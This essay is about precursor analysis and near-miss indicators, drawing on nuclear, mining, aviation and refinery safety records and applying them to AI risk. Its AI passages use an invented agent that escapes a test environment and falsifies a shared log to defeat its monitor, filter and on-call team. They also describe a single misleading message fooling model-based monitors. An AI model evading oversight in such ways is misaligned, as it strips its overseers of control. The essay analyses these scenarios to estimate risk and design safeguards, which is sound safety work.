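Nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Reviewers screened out 141 of them and analyzed the other 24, which yielded nine precursors. Inspectors found a tenth, a generator failure at Waterford for which the plant had filed no event report. Two of the ten results were still preliminary when the NRC published them in April 2025. Six of the ten involved emergency diesel generators or the ventilation they need.

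Seven of the ten have a color instead of a precise probability, because the NRC reuses the ratings from its inspections. All seven are "White", which means a probability of at least 1 in a million but less than 1 in 100,000 on the scale in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*.

The program found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, fewer than in any earlier ten-year period. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. Without them, the total would have been roughly a third as large, but the count would have fallen only to 72.

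The NRC found no significant upward trend in precursors over the decade and takes this as a sign that its oversight remains effective. That is weak evidence when two events dominate the total, because random variation could easily hide a real change in risk. The 16 precursors involving generator failures in the latest three years also count against that conclusion. They tie the program's record, although the ten-year trend isn't statistically significant.

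The NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on June 16, 2026. According to a notice in that day's Federal Register (2026), no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal 2025 met the NRC's criteria for an "abnormal occurrence". The NRC includes significant precursors in its abnormal occurrence reports, so there was presumably no precursor at or above 1 in 1,000 that year.

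### Adding up the near misses

To estimate how often the whole industry would damage a core, an analyst can add up the conditional probabilities and divide by the exposure:

rate = (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>*k*</sub>) / *T*

Each *p* is the probability of core damage given one precursor, and *T* is the number of reactor-years. The NRC uses this formula to calculate a yearly index of risk.

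Suppose 100 reactors run for a year without core damage but have eleven precursors, one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage and ten with a 1 in 100,000 chance each. These probabilities add up to 0.0011, which over 100 reactor-years gives an estimated rate of about one damaged core in 90,000 reactor-years. From the absence of core damage alone, the rule of three would exclude only rates above 3 in 100 reactor-years. But the extra precision comes almost entirely from the failure probabilities in the event trees, and it disappears if those are wrong.

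Minarick and Kukielka (1982) made the program's first estimate in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They and their colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory searched about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors. They estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severely damaged cores per 1,000 reactor-years. About half of that estimate came from Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a core really was damaged in 1979.

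The estimate depended so heavily on one accident that nobody could say how far to trust it. William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge center that did the work, asked in the preface whether an accident like Three Mile Island was likely to happen once every four years or once every hundred. A simplified calculation suggested to him that the estimate could be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of 10 to 100.

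### The industry's challenge

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body set up by the nuclear industry, put together a team to check the most important precursors. Its report concluded in September 1982 that the estimate was 30 times too high.

Part of that gap arose because the institute answered a different question. As Minogue explains, it extended the exposure into 1982 without adding the precursors from after 1979, which would lower any rate. It also factored in the expected effect of repairs that followed Three Mile Island and other accidents. Those repairs matter for estimating the risk in 1983, but they don't show that the estimate for 1969–1979 was wrong.

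The institute's criticisms of the method were more relevant. It argued that the event trees left out equipment that plants had, that some of the failures had no bearing on core damage, and that analysts gave operators too little credit for improvising. The original analysts had allowed for recovery by multiplying each failure's contribution by 0.1, 0.5 or 1, depending on how likely they judged it that someone could fix the problem in time. Changing a 1 to 0.1 would cut that contribution tenfold. After considering the reviews, the NRC's contractors lowered their range by only about a quarter, to between 1.3 and 3.5 damaged cores per 1,000 reactor-years.

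Risk studies of individual plants gave an average of about 0.3 per 1,000. Minogue thought this figure and the precursor estimate were "not inconsistent" if one allowed for the uncertainties and left out the three worst events, whose causes he assumed had been fixed. But leaving out the worst events is bound to lower the estimate, and two of the three had exposed weaknesses in the risk studies. The studies could predict the general course of the accident at Three Mile Island, but they were poor at modeling operators who take a harmful action rather than fail to take a helpful one. An incident at the Rancho Seco plant in California arguably belonged to a class of accident that the studies had not covered.

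### Known biases

Minogue lists double counting among the method's problems. It can arise at another invented plant, where outside power fails once every ten years, the only backup generator is out of action 1% of the time, and the core is damaged whenever both are unavailable. The true rate of core damage is 0.1 × 0.01, or one damaged core in 1,000 reactor-years.

In 1,000 reactor-years, such plants would lose outside power about 100 times. The generator would work about 99 of those times, and an analyst would score each as a precursor with a probability of 0.01, for a total of about 1. The other time, the generator would fail and the core would be damaged, which adds another 1. The analyst would also score the periods when the generator was broken but the outside power stayed on. These would total about 10 reactor-years, in which one loss of outside power would be expected, so they add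 a third 1. The analyst would therefore estimate three damaged cores in 1,000 reactor-years, three times the true rate.

Other biases make the estimate too low. Reviewers may overlook a precursor, or a plant may describe an event badly. The NRC also counts at most one year of exposure when it scores a fault. Of the 90 precursors from 2009–2018 that involved faulty equipment or similar conditions, 23 had lasted at least a decade. The NRC partly corrects for this in its yearly index by counting a long-lasting fault again in each full year it existed.

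Some events are never assigned a probability. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that in 1990 the program identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyze or lacked enough information. A sum that leaves out those 53 could be missing the events that didn't fit the existing event trees.

These biases matter less when comparing years if they stay the same. After Three Mile Island, regulators required many changes to plants, and Sattison reports that the estimated rate fell 14-fold, from 2.3 damaged cores per 1,000 reactor-years in 1969–1979 to 0.16 in 1980–1981. Precursors were about as frequent per reactor-year as before, but were less dangerous on average, so a regulator who only counted them would have missed this improvement. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe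 core damage accidents*, the follow-up for 1980–1981, also found a fall in risk but could not show that every contributing decrease was statistically significant. Sattison advises against reading overall risk trends from the program's reports because analysts often changed their models and selection criteria.

The later safety record is only a rough check on the estimates. American commercial reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another severely damaged core. If the rate had stayed at 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, there would have been about nine such accidents, and the chance of having none would have been about 1 in 10,000. So the risk almost certainly fell. But the chance of having none was about 53% if the true rate was 0.16 per 1,000, and about 96% if it was 16 times lower still. Forty years of operation isn't enough to show which of those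 two rates is closer to the truth.

### An invented AI example

The same method can be applied to an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself. In this invented example, a developer tests an agent in a sealed-off computing environment and the agent gets out. Three safeguards remain, and a catastrophe follows if all of them fail:

- A monitoring program should notice the agent's unusual activity. It has a 0.1 chance of failing.
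- A network filter should keep the agent from reaching outside computers. It has a 0.05 chance of failing.
- An on-call team should cut off the agent's access in time. It has a 0.02 chance of failing.

If the failures are independent, the conditional probability of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. On the NRC's scale, this would be a precursor, but well short of a significant one.

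Suppose that all three safeguards rely on the same activity log, and that the monitoring program fails only when the agent has falsified the log. The filter then lets the agent through and the team never gets an alert. This is a shared-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. The chance of catastrophe is now the chance that the first safeguard fails, which is 0.1. That is 1,000 times higher than before, although the three failure rates haven't changed.

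The truth would probably lie somewhere in between. Let *c* be the chance that whatever defeats the monitoring program also defeats the other two safeguards. If it doesn't, they fail independently, with a joint probability of 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The conditional probability of catastrophe is then

0.1 × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.001]

| Chance that the same cause defeats the other two (*c*) | Conditional probability of catastrophe |
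|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 900 |
| 10% | about 1 in 100 |
| 100% | 1 in 10 |

Even a 1% chance of a shared cause makes the escape a significant precursor by the NRC's definition. When *c* is small but above about 1%, the estimated probability of disaster depends almost entirely on *c* and the first safeguard. Reducing the on-call team's failure rate from 2% to 1% would make almost no difference.

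Nuclear engineers have also had to deal with shared causes. In 2001 the NRC recorded a fault at Point Beach in Wisconsin that could have disabled all the auxiliary feedwater pumps at both of the plant's reactors. These pumps help cool the core when the normal water supply fails. Minogue thought much of the difference between the risk studies of the early 1980s and the precursor estimates came from shared causes and other subtle interactions, which those studies couldn't model.

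### What AI lacks

The NRC's program had an advantage from the start because plants already had to report their mishaps. Sattison notes that the NRC keeps permanent inspectors at every plant and can impose severe penalties, so compliance with the reporting law is "virtually absolute". But even with complete reports of AI incidents, an analyst would still need event trees, failure rates and some knowledge of how the safeguards depend on one another.

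The first NRC analysts used standard event trees for only four kinds of mishap: a loss of the main water supply, a loss of outside power, a small leak of coolant and a break in a steam pipe. This was crude, but American reactors came in only two basic types and the analysts were trying to predict a single outcome, core damage. AI catastrophes could take many forms. The safeguards against a chatbot helping someone make a pathogen would differ from those against an agent escaping from a test, and some would be run by organizations the developer doesn't control. AI also has no agreed equivalent of core damage. One candidate might be a model running on computers that its developer can't shut down, but that wouldn't happen in the pathogen example.

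Event trees improve when analysts use them on real events. After a transformer failed at the Clinton plant in Illinois in 2017, NRC analysts had to correct errors in the plant's event tree before they could score the event. Sattison adds that an event that fits nowhere on the existing trees is a warning that the risk model may be incomplete. AI developers could start collecting such events now, which would mean keeping reports that match no known path to catastrophe, even if nobody can assign them a probability.

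Nuclear plants regularly test their generators and pumps, and analysts can estimate failure rates by counting the failures in those tests. But the counts can be small. The first report, for example, derived its failure rate for auxiliary feedwater systems from only eight events. Different analysts can also reach very different results. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry, compares the risk studies of two plants built to the same design, Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas. Some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core in Callaway's study than in Wolf Creek's. These studies were not part of the precursor program, but the program's analysts also have to rely on models of each plant.

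An AI developer can test safeguards more cheaply, for example by staging thousands of escape attempts and counting how many the monitoring program misses. But it is hard to know whether real attempts would resemble the staged ones. A monitoring program that catches 90% of escape attempts by one model may also catch far fewer by the next, whereas a diesel generator's failure rate doesn't change when its manufacturer improves a different product. The risk studies have long handled harmful human actions poorly, and they may have the same trouble with AI agents, which can also choose actions that nobody put on the tree.

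Safeguards may not fail independently. Reactor safeguards can share a power supply, a design error or a badly trained maintenance crew, and engineers can look for these links. AI safeguards may share weaknesses that are harder to inspect. If a developer uses copies of one language model to monitor the agent, filter its messages and summarize alerts for the on-call team, a single misleading message might fool all three. Unlike a storm that disables a generator, the agent may also look for such a weakness on purpose.

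### How wide is the range?

A quantitative AI risk model would similarly combine the number of escapes or attempted misuses in a year, the chance that each safeguard fails, and the chance that what follows causes catastrophic harm. Incident reports might supply the yearly count, and staged tests could help estimate how often safeguards fail, but the chance of catastrophic harm would have to come from expert judgment.

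When a model multiplies its inputs, small errors in them grow quickly. Suppose each of the three failure rates in the invented example could be off by a factor of three in either direction. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the conditional probability of catastrophe could be anywhere from about 1 in 270,000 to 1 in 370. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the typical range is roughly 1 in 67,000 to 1 in 1,500. Neither range allows for a shared cause, which could raise the figure to 1 in 10, or for a path to catastrophe missing from the event tree. A developer who reported only the central figure of 1 in 10,000 would leave out most of what an overseer needs to know.

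Data on near misses can narrow the range somewhat. If agents had escaped in this way 30 times without a catastrophe, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 10%, at 95% confidence, on the probability that such an escape leads to catastrophe. That is more informative than a few years without a catastrophe, because each escape would have tested the remaining safeguards. Details of the escapes would be even more useful. If the monitoring program had missed three of the 30 and the network filter had stopped the agent all three times, we would know that the two safeguards don't always fail together, though three cases couldn't rule out that they often do.

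Minogue ranked the uses of precursor analysis by reliability. He put identifying the most dangerous events first, finding accident paths that existing studies had missed second, and estimating the overall accident rate last, because estimates depend more on extrapolation and less on observation the further they go along the event tree. This suggests that an AI overseer should first ask which incidents came closest to disaster, and estimate the yearly probability of catastrophe later.

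For AI, however, even the ranking of incidents by danger can depend on whether safeguards share a cause of failure. Suppose that in a second incident only the on-call team, with its 2% chance of failing, was left to stop the agent. If safeguards fail independently, the second incident was 200 times more dangerous than the first escape, which had three safeguards remaining, but if the falsified log would have defeated all three, the first escape was five times more dangerous than the second incident. A developer can test this before the next real escape by staging one with the monitoring program disabled, feeding the other safeguards the same false log, and checking whether they still stop the agent.

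## Do frequent small failures predict rare large ones?

Precursor analysis needs event trees and failure rates, which AI developers mostly lack. A simpler method is to count small failures and assume that large ones rise and fall with them. Workplace safety programs have relied on that assumption since the 1930s, and researchers have tested it at mines, building sites, airlines and chemical plants.

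### Heinrich's triangle

The assumption goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American safety specialist who studied insurance records. Heinrich estimated that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents that hurt nobody. The numbers form a triangle, with the 300 at the bottom and the single major injury on top. Heinrich based the ratio on about 50,000 incidents, according to *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018). Nobody can check the ratio, because the original data are unavailable. It is also unclear whether the data came from one workplace or a whole industry, according to *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020).

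Safety managers have drawn two claims from the triangle. One is that the ratio is stable, so a site with 30 harmless incidents should expect about 0.1 major injuries. The other is that minor and major accidents have the same causes, so preventing the minor ones also prevents the major ones. Either claim could be true without the other. If a factory doubles its workforce, cut fingers and boiler explosions may both double, but issuing gloves to prevent cuts won't prevent explosions. Conversely, worn brakes may cause both dented bumpers and deaths, in a ratio that depends on how fast people drive.

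The ratio of nonfatal injuries to deaths has not stayed stable. In American construction, the rate of nonfatal injuries fell sharply between 2010 and 2021 while the death rate levelled off, according to *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things…* (2024). If the ratio were fixed, the two rates would have fallen together. Companies may have stopped recording some minor injuries, which would explain part of the gap. But the ratio would then be no more useful to an overseer, who sees only the recorded injuries.

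### Near misses and deaths in American mines

The largest tests of whether small events predict large ones come from mining. American mines must report deaths and injuries, and also certain dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as roof falls, explosions and hoist failures. Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, followed 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. They examined whether a mine with more injuries or near misses in one year was more likely to have a fatal event in the next. The sample contained 413 fatal events, and the model had this form:

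ln(odds of a fatal event this year) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> × (near misses last year) + *b*<sub>2</sub> × ln(hours worked this year)

The odds are the probability of a fatal event divided by the probability of none. Each extra near miss multiplies the odds by the odds ratio, *e* to the power *b*<sub>1</sub>. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that near misses don't help predict fatal events. The researchers ran the same model for three classes of injury. Yorio and Moore had earlier analyzed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 in a similar way, with and without adjustments.

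| Each additional event in the previous year | 2000–2012, unadjusted | 2000–2012, adjusted for hours and other events | 2006–2017, adjusted for hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Injury needing treatment, no lost days | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.02 |
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 | not significant |

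Near misses are the only events that predicted deaths in all three analyses, but the effect is small. For a mine with a 1 in 500 chance of a fatal event in the coming year, ten extra near misses would raise the chance to about 1 in 370. A regulator could use this to decide which of thousands of mines to inspect first, but the manager of a single mine would learn little from it, since the chance of a year without a death would still be 99.7%.

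The difference between the first two columns comes largely from exposure. A big mine has more accidents of every kind, so its minor injuries predict deaths even if nothing else connects them. In the earlier study, a mine with 2.7 times the working hours had about twice the odds of a fatal event. After the model adjusted for hours and the other types of event, the two middle classes of injury no longer predicted fatal events.

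Disabling injuries were the strongest predictor in the earlier study but had no significant effect in the later one, although the two study periods overlap by seven years. These injuries are rare (1,613 in 13 years, against 22,140 near misses), so a few mines could change the result.

Whether these data form a triangle depends on how the analyst defines severity. They don't under the official categories, because injuries without lost days predicted deaths better than injuries with lost days. Yorio and Moore then grouped mines by total working days lost or restricted in a year. After adjustment for hours, mines with 17 to 100 such days had 1.75 times the odds of a fatal event, and mines with more than 100 had 2.69 times the odds, compared with mines that had none. Heinrich's followers would expect this gradient. But Yorio and Moore tried several cut-offs and chose the ones that separated the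 mines most clearly, so the gradient partly reflects that choice.

The common-cause claim has less support. In Moore and colleagues' data, roof falls made up 73% of the near misses but only 9% of the deaths. The leading cause of death was powered haulage (trucks, conveyors and similar equipment), at 29%. It accounted for just 0.4% of the near misses, presumably because mines don't have to report when a truck narrowly misses a miner, so most close calls of this kind were left out.

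Near misses may predict deaths because badly run mines have both more roof falls and more truck accidents. But part of the effect may only show that underground mines are more dangerous than gravel pits. Roof falls happen underground, and nearly half of the mines in both samples were sand and gravel operations, which have no roof. The models adjusted for hours worked but not for the type of mine.

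A death also changes what miners report. In the year after a fatal event, a mine reported 67% more near misses, while none of the three classes of injury rose significantly. If the mine had simply become more dangerous, injuries should have risen too, so people probably became more willing to report near misses. A rising count of near misses can therefore reflect either more danger or more willingness to report it.

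Finally, these studies predict deaths rather than disasters. To keep single events from dominating the results, the researchers counted the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people, as one fatal event, the same as an accident that killed one person. Most fatal events killed only one person, so near misses may predict those accidents without predicting disasters like Upper Big Branch.

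### What injures and what kills

The 2024 construction study tested the common-cause claim directly. Seventeen safety experts chose seven factors that might distinguish serious accidents from minor ones, and researchers collected 38 real cases. They removed any mention of the outcome before a panel of the experts judged which factors were present in each. Four of the factors show the range of results:

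| Factor | Serious injury or death (13 cases) | High-energy near miss (12 cases) | Minor injury (13 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adequate direct control | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Work plan missing or not followed | 92% | 75% | 23% |
| Poor hazard recognition | 92% | 92% | 54% |
| Workers used to the risk | 77% | 75% | 85% |

A direct control is a physical safeguard, such as a guardrail, that works even when someone makes a mistake. Only the first two factors differed significantly between serious and minor injuries. The researchers conclude that human factors don't distinguish the two, but 13 cases in each group are too few to show that. The difference in poor hazard recognition, 92% against 54%, might well be significant in a larger sample.

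The most striking row of the table follows partly from the study's definitions. The study defines a high-energy near miss as exposure to more than 1,500 joules (about what a 75-kilogram person gains in a two-meter fall) without a direct control, so the 100% in the middle column was guaranteed. It defines a minor injury as one involving less than 500 joules, such as a bruise from tripping, and few building sites have a physical safeguard against tripping. A better test would have included minor injuries from high-energy hazards, such as a sprained ankle from a roof fall.

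Hazards differ in how much harm they can do. Consistent with this, a Dutch analysis of 23,000 serious accidents by Bellamy, cited by Yorio and colleagues, found that minor accidents reveal the causes of severe ones only within the same type of hazard. Even then, causes contribute to minor and severe accidents in different proportions. Among explosions, a ventilation failure contributed to 36% of the fatal accidents and 13% of the others. Someone studying only small explosions would have identified ventilation as a danger but underestimated its role in fatal ones.

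### Airlines with more incidents and fewer deaths

Airlines offer a harsher test, because fatal crashes are so rare. Arnold Barnett of MIT measures airline safety by the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it. Barnett (1997), in *World Aviation Safety Data*, compared that death risk with the rates of lesser events at major American airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. The correlations, which would be 1 if the two measures rose in perfect step and −1 if one always fell as the other rose, were all negative:

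| Events counted | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Accidents and incidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Airlines that had more problems of all kinds had, if anything, fewer passenger deaths. Excluding minor problems should have improved the count as a predictor of deaths, but it made it worse.

These numbers rest on very few crashes. The large American airlines had only about seven that killed passengers in those six years, and four of those were at USAir. One more crash at a different airline could have changed every figure in the table. If the comparison covered ten airlines, for example, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.34 would turn up by chance about one time in three. Barnett's data show that a passenger in this period could not have used event rates to avoid the airlines where people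 died, but they include too few crashes to show that incidents make an airline safer.

Better reporting could also produce a negative correlation. Two airlines might each have 100 incidents per million flights, but one encourages its pilots to report them and records 80, while the other discourages reporting and records 30. If the first airline also learns from its reports and has fewer crashes, the airline with more recorded incidents will be the safer one. This explanation fits minor incidents, which a crew can keep to itself, better than serious accidents, which an airline can hardly hide. Serious accidents had the strongest negative correlation, and chance is a more plausible reason for it.

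Barnett notes that accidents and incidents per flight doubled on domestic American flights between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while the death risk fell by two-thirds. Anyone using the event rate as a surrogate for death risk would have concluded that flying was becoming twice as dangerous.

### Weighting near misses by severity

In a later talk, *Airlines as Baseball Players*, Barnett proposed weighting each near miss by the harm that similar events usually do. The title refers to the Oakland Athletics, a baseball team that judged players in a comparable way. He measures harm in full-crash equivalents, where an event that kills everyone on board counts as 1 and one that kills a tenth of the passengers counts as 0.1. The weights serve the same purpose as the NRC's conditional probabilities, but they come from historical averages instead of event trees.

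Barnett's example is the runway incursion, in which a plane, vehicle or person is on a runway at the wrong time. Suppose 2% of category A incursions, the most serious kind, end in a deadly collision, and such a collision kills half the passengers on one airliner on average. Each category A incursion then counts as 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 of a crash that kills every passenger. A year with seven of them and no deaths would score 0.07, because the absence of deaths would count as luck.

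The weights are hard to choose, though. From 1994 to 2007, American airports had 199 incursions in category A, 297 in category B and 1,152 in category C, the least serious of the three. Three incursions were fatal, and one of those killed every passenger on a commercial plane. An analyst could assign that crash to category A alone, so that each A incursion counts as 1/199. Or the analyst could spread it equally over all 1,648 incursions. Compare two invented years under each rule:

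| | Category A | Category C | Score if only A counts | Score if all count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Year 2 | 5 | 150 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The first rule makes year 1 four times as dangerous as year 2, and the second makes year 2 more than twice as dangerous as year 1. Giving A incursions the most weight and C incursions the least seems more sensible than either rule, but three fatal events are too few to set the weights.

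With three MIT students, Barnett applied the method to about 5,000 accidents and incidents from 1994 to 2008. Some of the results for passengers on scheduled American flights were:

| Year | Actual death risk per flight | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 in 6.6 million | 1 in 6.3 million |
| 1999 | 1 in 129 million | 1 in 5.8 million |
| 2003 | 1 in 9.3 million | 1 in 10.2 million |
| 2007 | 0 | 1 in 14.8 million |

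By the actual record, flying was about twenty times safer in 1999 than in 1995, then far more dangerous by 2003. Based on the weighted estimates, it seems that 1999 was a lucky year and that the real improvement came later and more gradually. That is easier to believe, although Barnett says the work required many judgment calls, none of them self-evidently correct.

Midair collisions are the closest parallel to AI catastrophes. No scheduled American airliner was in one between 1994 and 2008, but airliners had 65 critical near-collisions and 372 potentially dangerous ones. Barnett thought it was artificial to estimate the risk as zero, but he also saw serious problems with any positive estimate. The only collisions to learn from were 37 between private planes, which fly under different conditions.

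### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which shot out of a vent stack and exploded. The accident killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion, according to the CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). (The CSB, or Chemical Safety Board, is the federal agency that investigates such accidents.)

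The refinery had a very low injury rate at the time, but its process safety program was "in shambles", says Bill Hoyle, a retired manager of investigations at the CSB, in Safety+Health's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'*. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials inside tanks and pipes, whereas injury rates mostly reflect slips, trips and falls. A company can reduce falls by improving its handrails without learning whether a tower's level gauge works.

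Injury rates also misdirected the regulator. *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Oil & Gas Journal) reports that OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. OSHA carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had a history of fatal accidents.

One refinery could be an exception. *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) matched the injury rates of 1,086 American facilities with their records of chemical accidents from 1996 to 2000. At 53 of them, an accident had killed someone, forced people to evacuate or shelter, harmed the environment or caused at least $100,000 of damage. Those facilities had injury rates 24% lower than the rest.

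The main reason was the type of plant. Poultry processors have many injuries but few dangerous chemicals, and petrochemical plants have the opposite. Elliott and colleagues therefore gave each facility a hazard score. For each regulated chemical, they divided the largest amount on site by the legal reporting threshold and added the base-2 logarithm of the result to the score, so a chemical held at eight times its threshold adds 3. After they adjusted for this score, injury rates had no significant relationship with major accidents. Facilities with more than ten injuries per 100 workers a year seemed somewhat more likely to have chemical accidents that injured people, but this could have been chance. With only 53 facilities in the major-accident group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even so, its results don't support companies that cite a low injury rate as evidence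 against a disaster.

Confounding affected the results for both mines and chemical plants, but in opposite directions. Differences in mine size made small events look like better predictors of large ones than they were, while differences in the type of hazard at chemical plants made a low injury rate look like a sign of danger.

### Four tiers of indicators

After Texas City, the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the steelworkers' union to create better indicators. The union withdrew in 2009, complaining that the committee was unbalanced, and the API published its standard, Recommended Practice 754, in 2010. It has four tiers:

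| Tier | What a site counts | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the greatest consequences | Public reporting |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve that has to open | Internal |
| 4 | Weaknesses in management, such as overdue repairs or missed training | Internal |

This is Heinrich's triangle applied to a single type of hazard. Each tier concerns the escape of dangerous material, so a worker's sprained ankle doesn't count. In principle, that meets Bellamy's condition.

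In *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754* (2012), Manuel Gomez, the CSB's director of recommendations, found a different weakness: Tier 1 events are too rare to show most changes in a site's rate. A refinery with 2,000 workers would have only one or two a year, and about 80% of American refineries have fewer than 1,000 workers. At many sites, a statistician could detect only a doubling of the rate or more. Even a doubling is easy to miss in a single year. If a site's average rises from one event a year to two, it still has a 41% chance of recording one or none. Tier 3 and 4 events are more frequent, but each site defines them differently, so nobody can use them to compare sites.

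Few studies have directly tested whether the tiers predict disasters. *Correlating Process Safety Leading Indicators with Performance* (Forest, 2012) describes methods for checking whether near misses and activations of safety equipment correlate with process incidents. A positive result would connect Tier 3 with the tiers above it, but would not show whether Tier 1 events predict explosions like the one at Texas City.

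There is some evidence that measures of management predict incidents. Yorio and colleagues describe a study of 28 offshore oil and gas installations in which workers' views of safety predicted incidents over the following year. But incidents in the preceding year also predicted those views, so the survey responses partly reflected earlier incidents.

Gomez wanted the next revision to use data to test how well the indicators predict. The CSB closed its recommendation as acceptably met, noting in its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) that the third edition had made severity weighting mandatory. The CSB based this decision on what the standard contains and how the committee wrote it, neither of which shows that a refinery with good scores is less likely to explode.

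### Choosing which AI failures to count

Suppose an AI developer records 10,000 wrong answers from its chatbot in a year, and 40 cases in which its agents ran commands without permission. If the number of wrong answers halves, the chatbot has improved, but an overseer has learned as little about the risk of agents escaping control as BP learned about its towers from counting falls. The 40 unauthorized commands are more useful to the overseer because they could be precursors to an escape.

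Some of these events are more useful than others. One agent may have tried to open a blocked web page, while another used a stolen password that would also have let it delete a hospital's records. Overseers could separate such events by adapting the construction study's definition of a high-energy near miss, which depends on how much harm was possible and whether a safeguard was in place. For an AI agent, they would ask what harm its access would have allowed it to do, and whether anything except its own choice prevented that harm. They could apply this test even to an event that did no damage. But no unit measures an AI agent's potential for harm the way the joule measures energy, so two developers might score the same event very differently.

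Comparing developers is even harder. Dividing by agent-hours would adjust for exposure, but agents that draft advertisements and agents that run power grids differ as much as poultry processors and petrochemical plants. A developer could have the most unauthorized commands per hour and the lowest risk of catastrophe. Counts may also rise because a developer has started looking harder for incidents. The mining data suggest checking for this by comparing the count with an outcome that is hard to overlook, such as a customer's system going down. If reports of unauthorized commands double and outages stay level, better detection is a reasonable first guess.

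Even a well-chosen count needs some large events to calibrate it. The mining studies covered hundreds of deaths, and Barnett had three fatal runway incursions, but AI has had no catastrophes. Researchers could already test whether unauthorized commands predict moderately serious harm, such as the loss of a company's data. A positive result would justify sending inspectors first to the developers with the worst counts. Researchers still wouldn't know how often such losses lead to something a thousand times worse, just as they can't use the mining studies to predict which mine will have the next explosion that kills 29 people.

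## Were there warnings before major disasters, and why did they go unheeded?

Counts of small failures across a whole industry are weak predictors of disaster. Investigators usually start from a single disaster and look for earlier warnings, and they nearly always find some. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that the hazards behind catastrophes such as Three Mile Island and Challenger were well known beforehand, and that organizations failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. If so, overseers of AI could learn a lot before the first catastrophe. But a warning that is obvious afterwards may have been hard to pick out from hundreds of others at the time.

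### Davis-Besse, 1977

Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same accident began at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio. Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors. On September 24, 1977, a false signal cut off the water to one of Davis-Besse's steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened. According to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, the valve opened and closed nine times, then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it, and NRC records show that pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes.

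The operators had no gauge for the water in the core, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the tank. The tank's gauge therefore read high while the reactor was losing water. The operators concluded that they had plenty of water and shut off the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they realized that the valve was open and closed a backup valve behind it. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power on nearly new fuel, so it produced little heat and nothing was damaged.

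Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, described the danger in a memo, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*. Dunn wrote that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, and proposed a rule for when operators could safely turn off the pumps. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had separately noticed much the same problem. None of their warnings reached the operators of other plants.

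On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and stayed open for more than two hours. The pressurizer gauge read high, and the operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not reduced the flow.

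Dunn foresaw this without statistics. A valve and a crew had both failed, and the reactor had survived partly because it happened to be at low power, so Dunn asked what would have happened at full power. The regulator was concentrating on large pipe breaks, although a 1974 government study had found that small leaks were much more likely and could do the same harm. The Commission noted that, by that study's figures, American plants had already run long enough for an accident like Three Mile Island to be expected. At Babcock & Wilcox, staff who dealt with the plants worried that Dunn's rule might let the cooling system fill completely with water, and the company still hadn't settled the question when the accident happened.

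### Challenger, 1986

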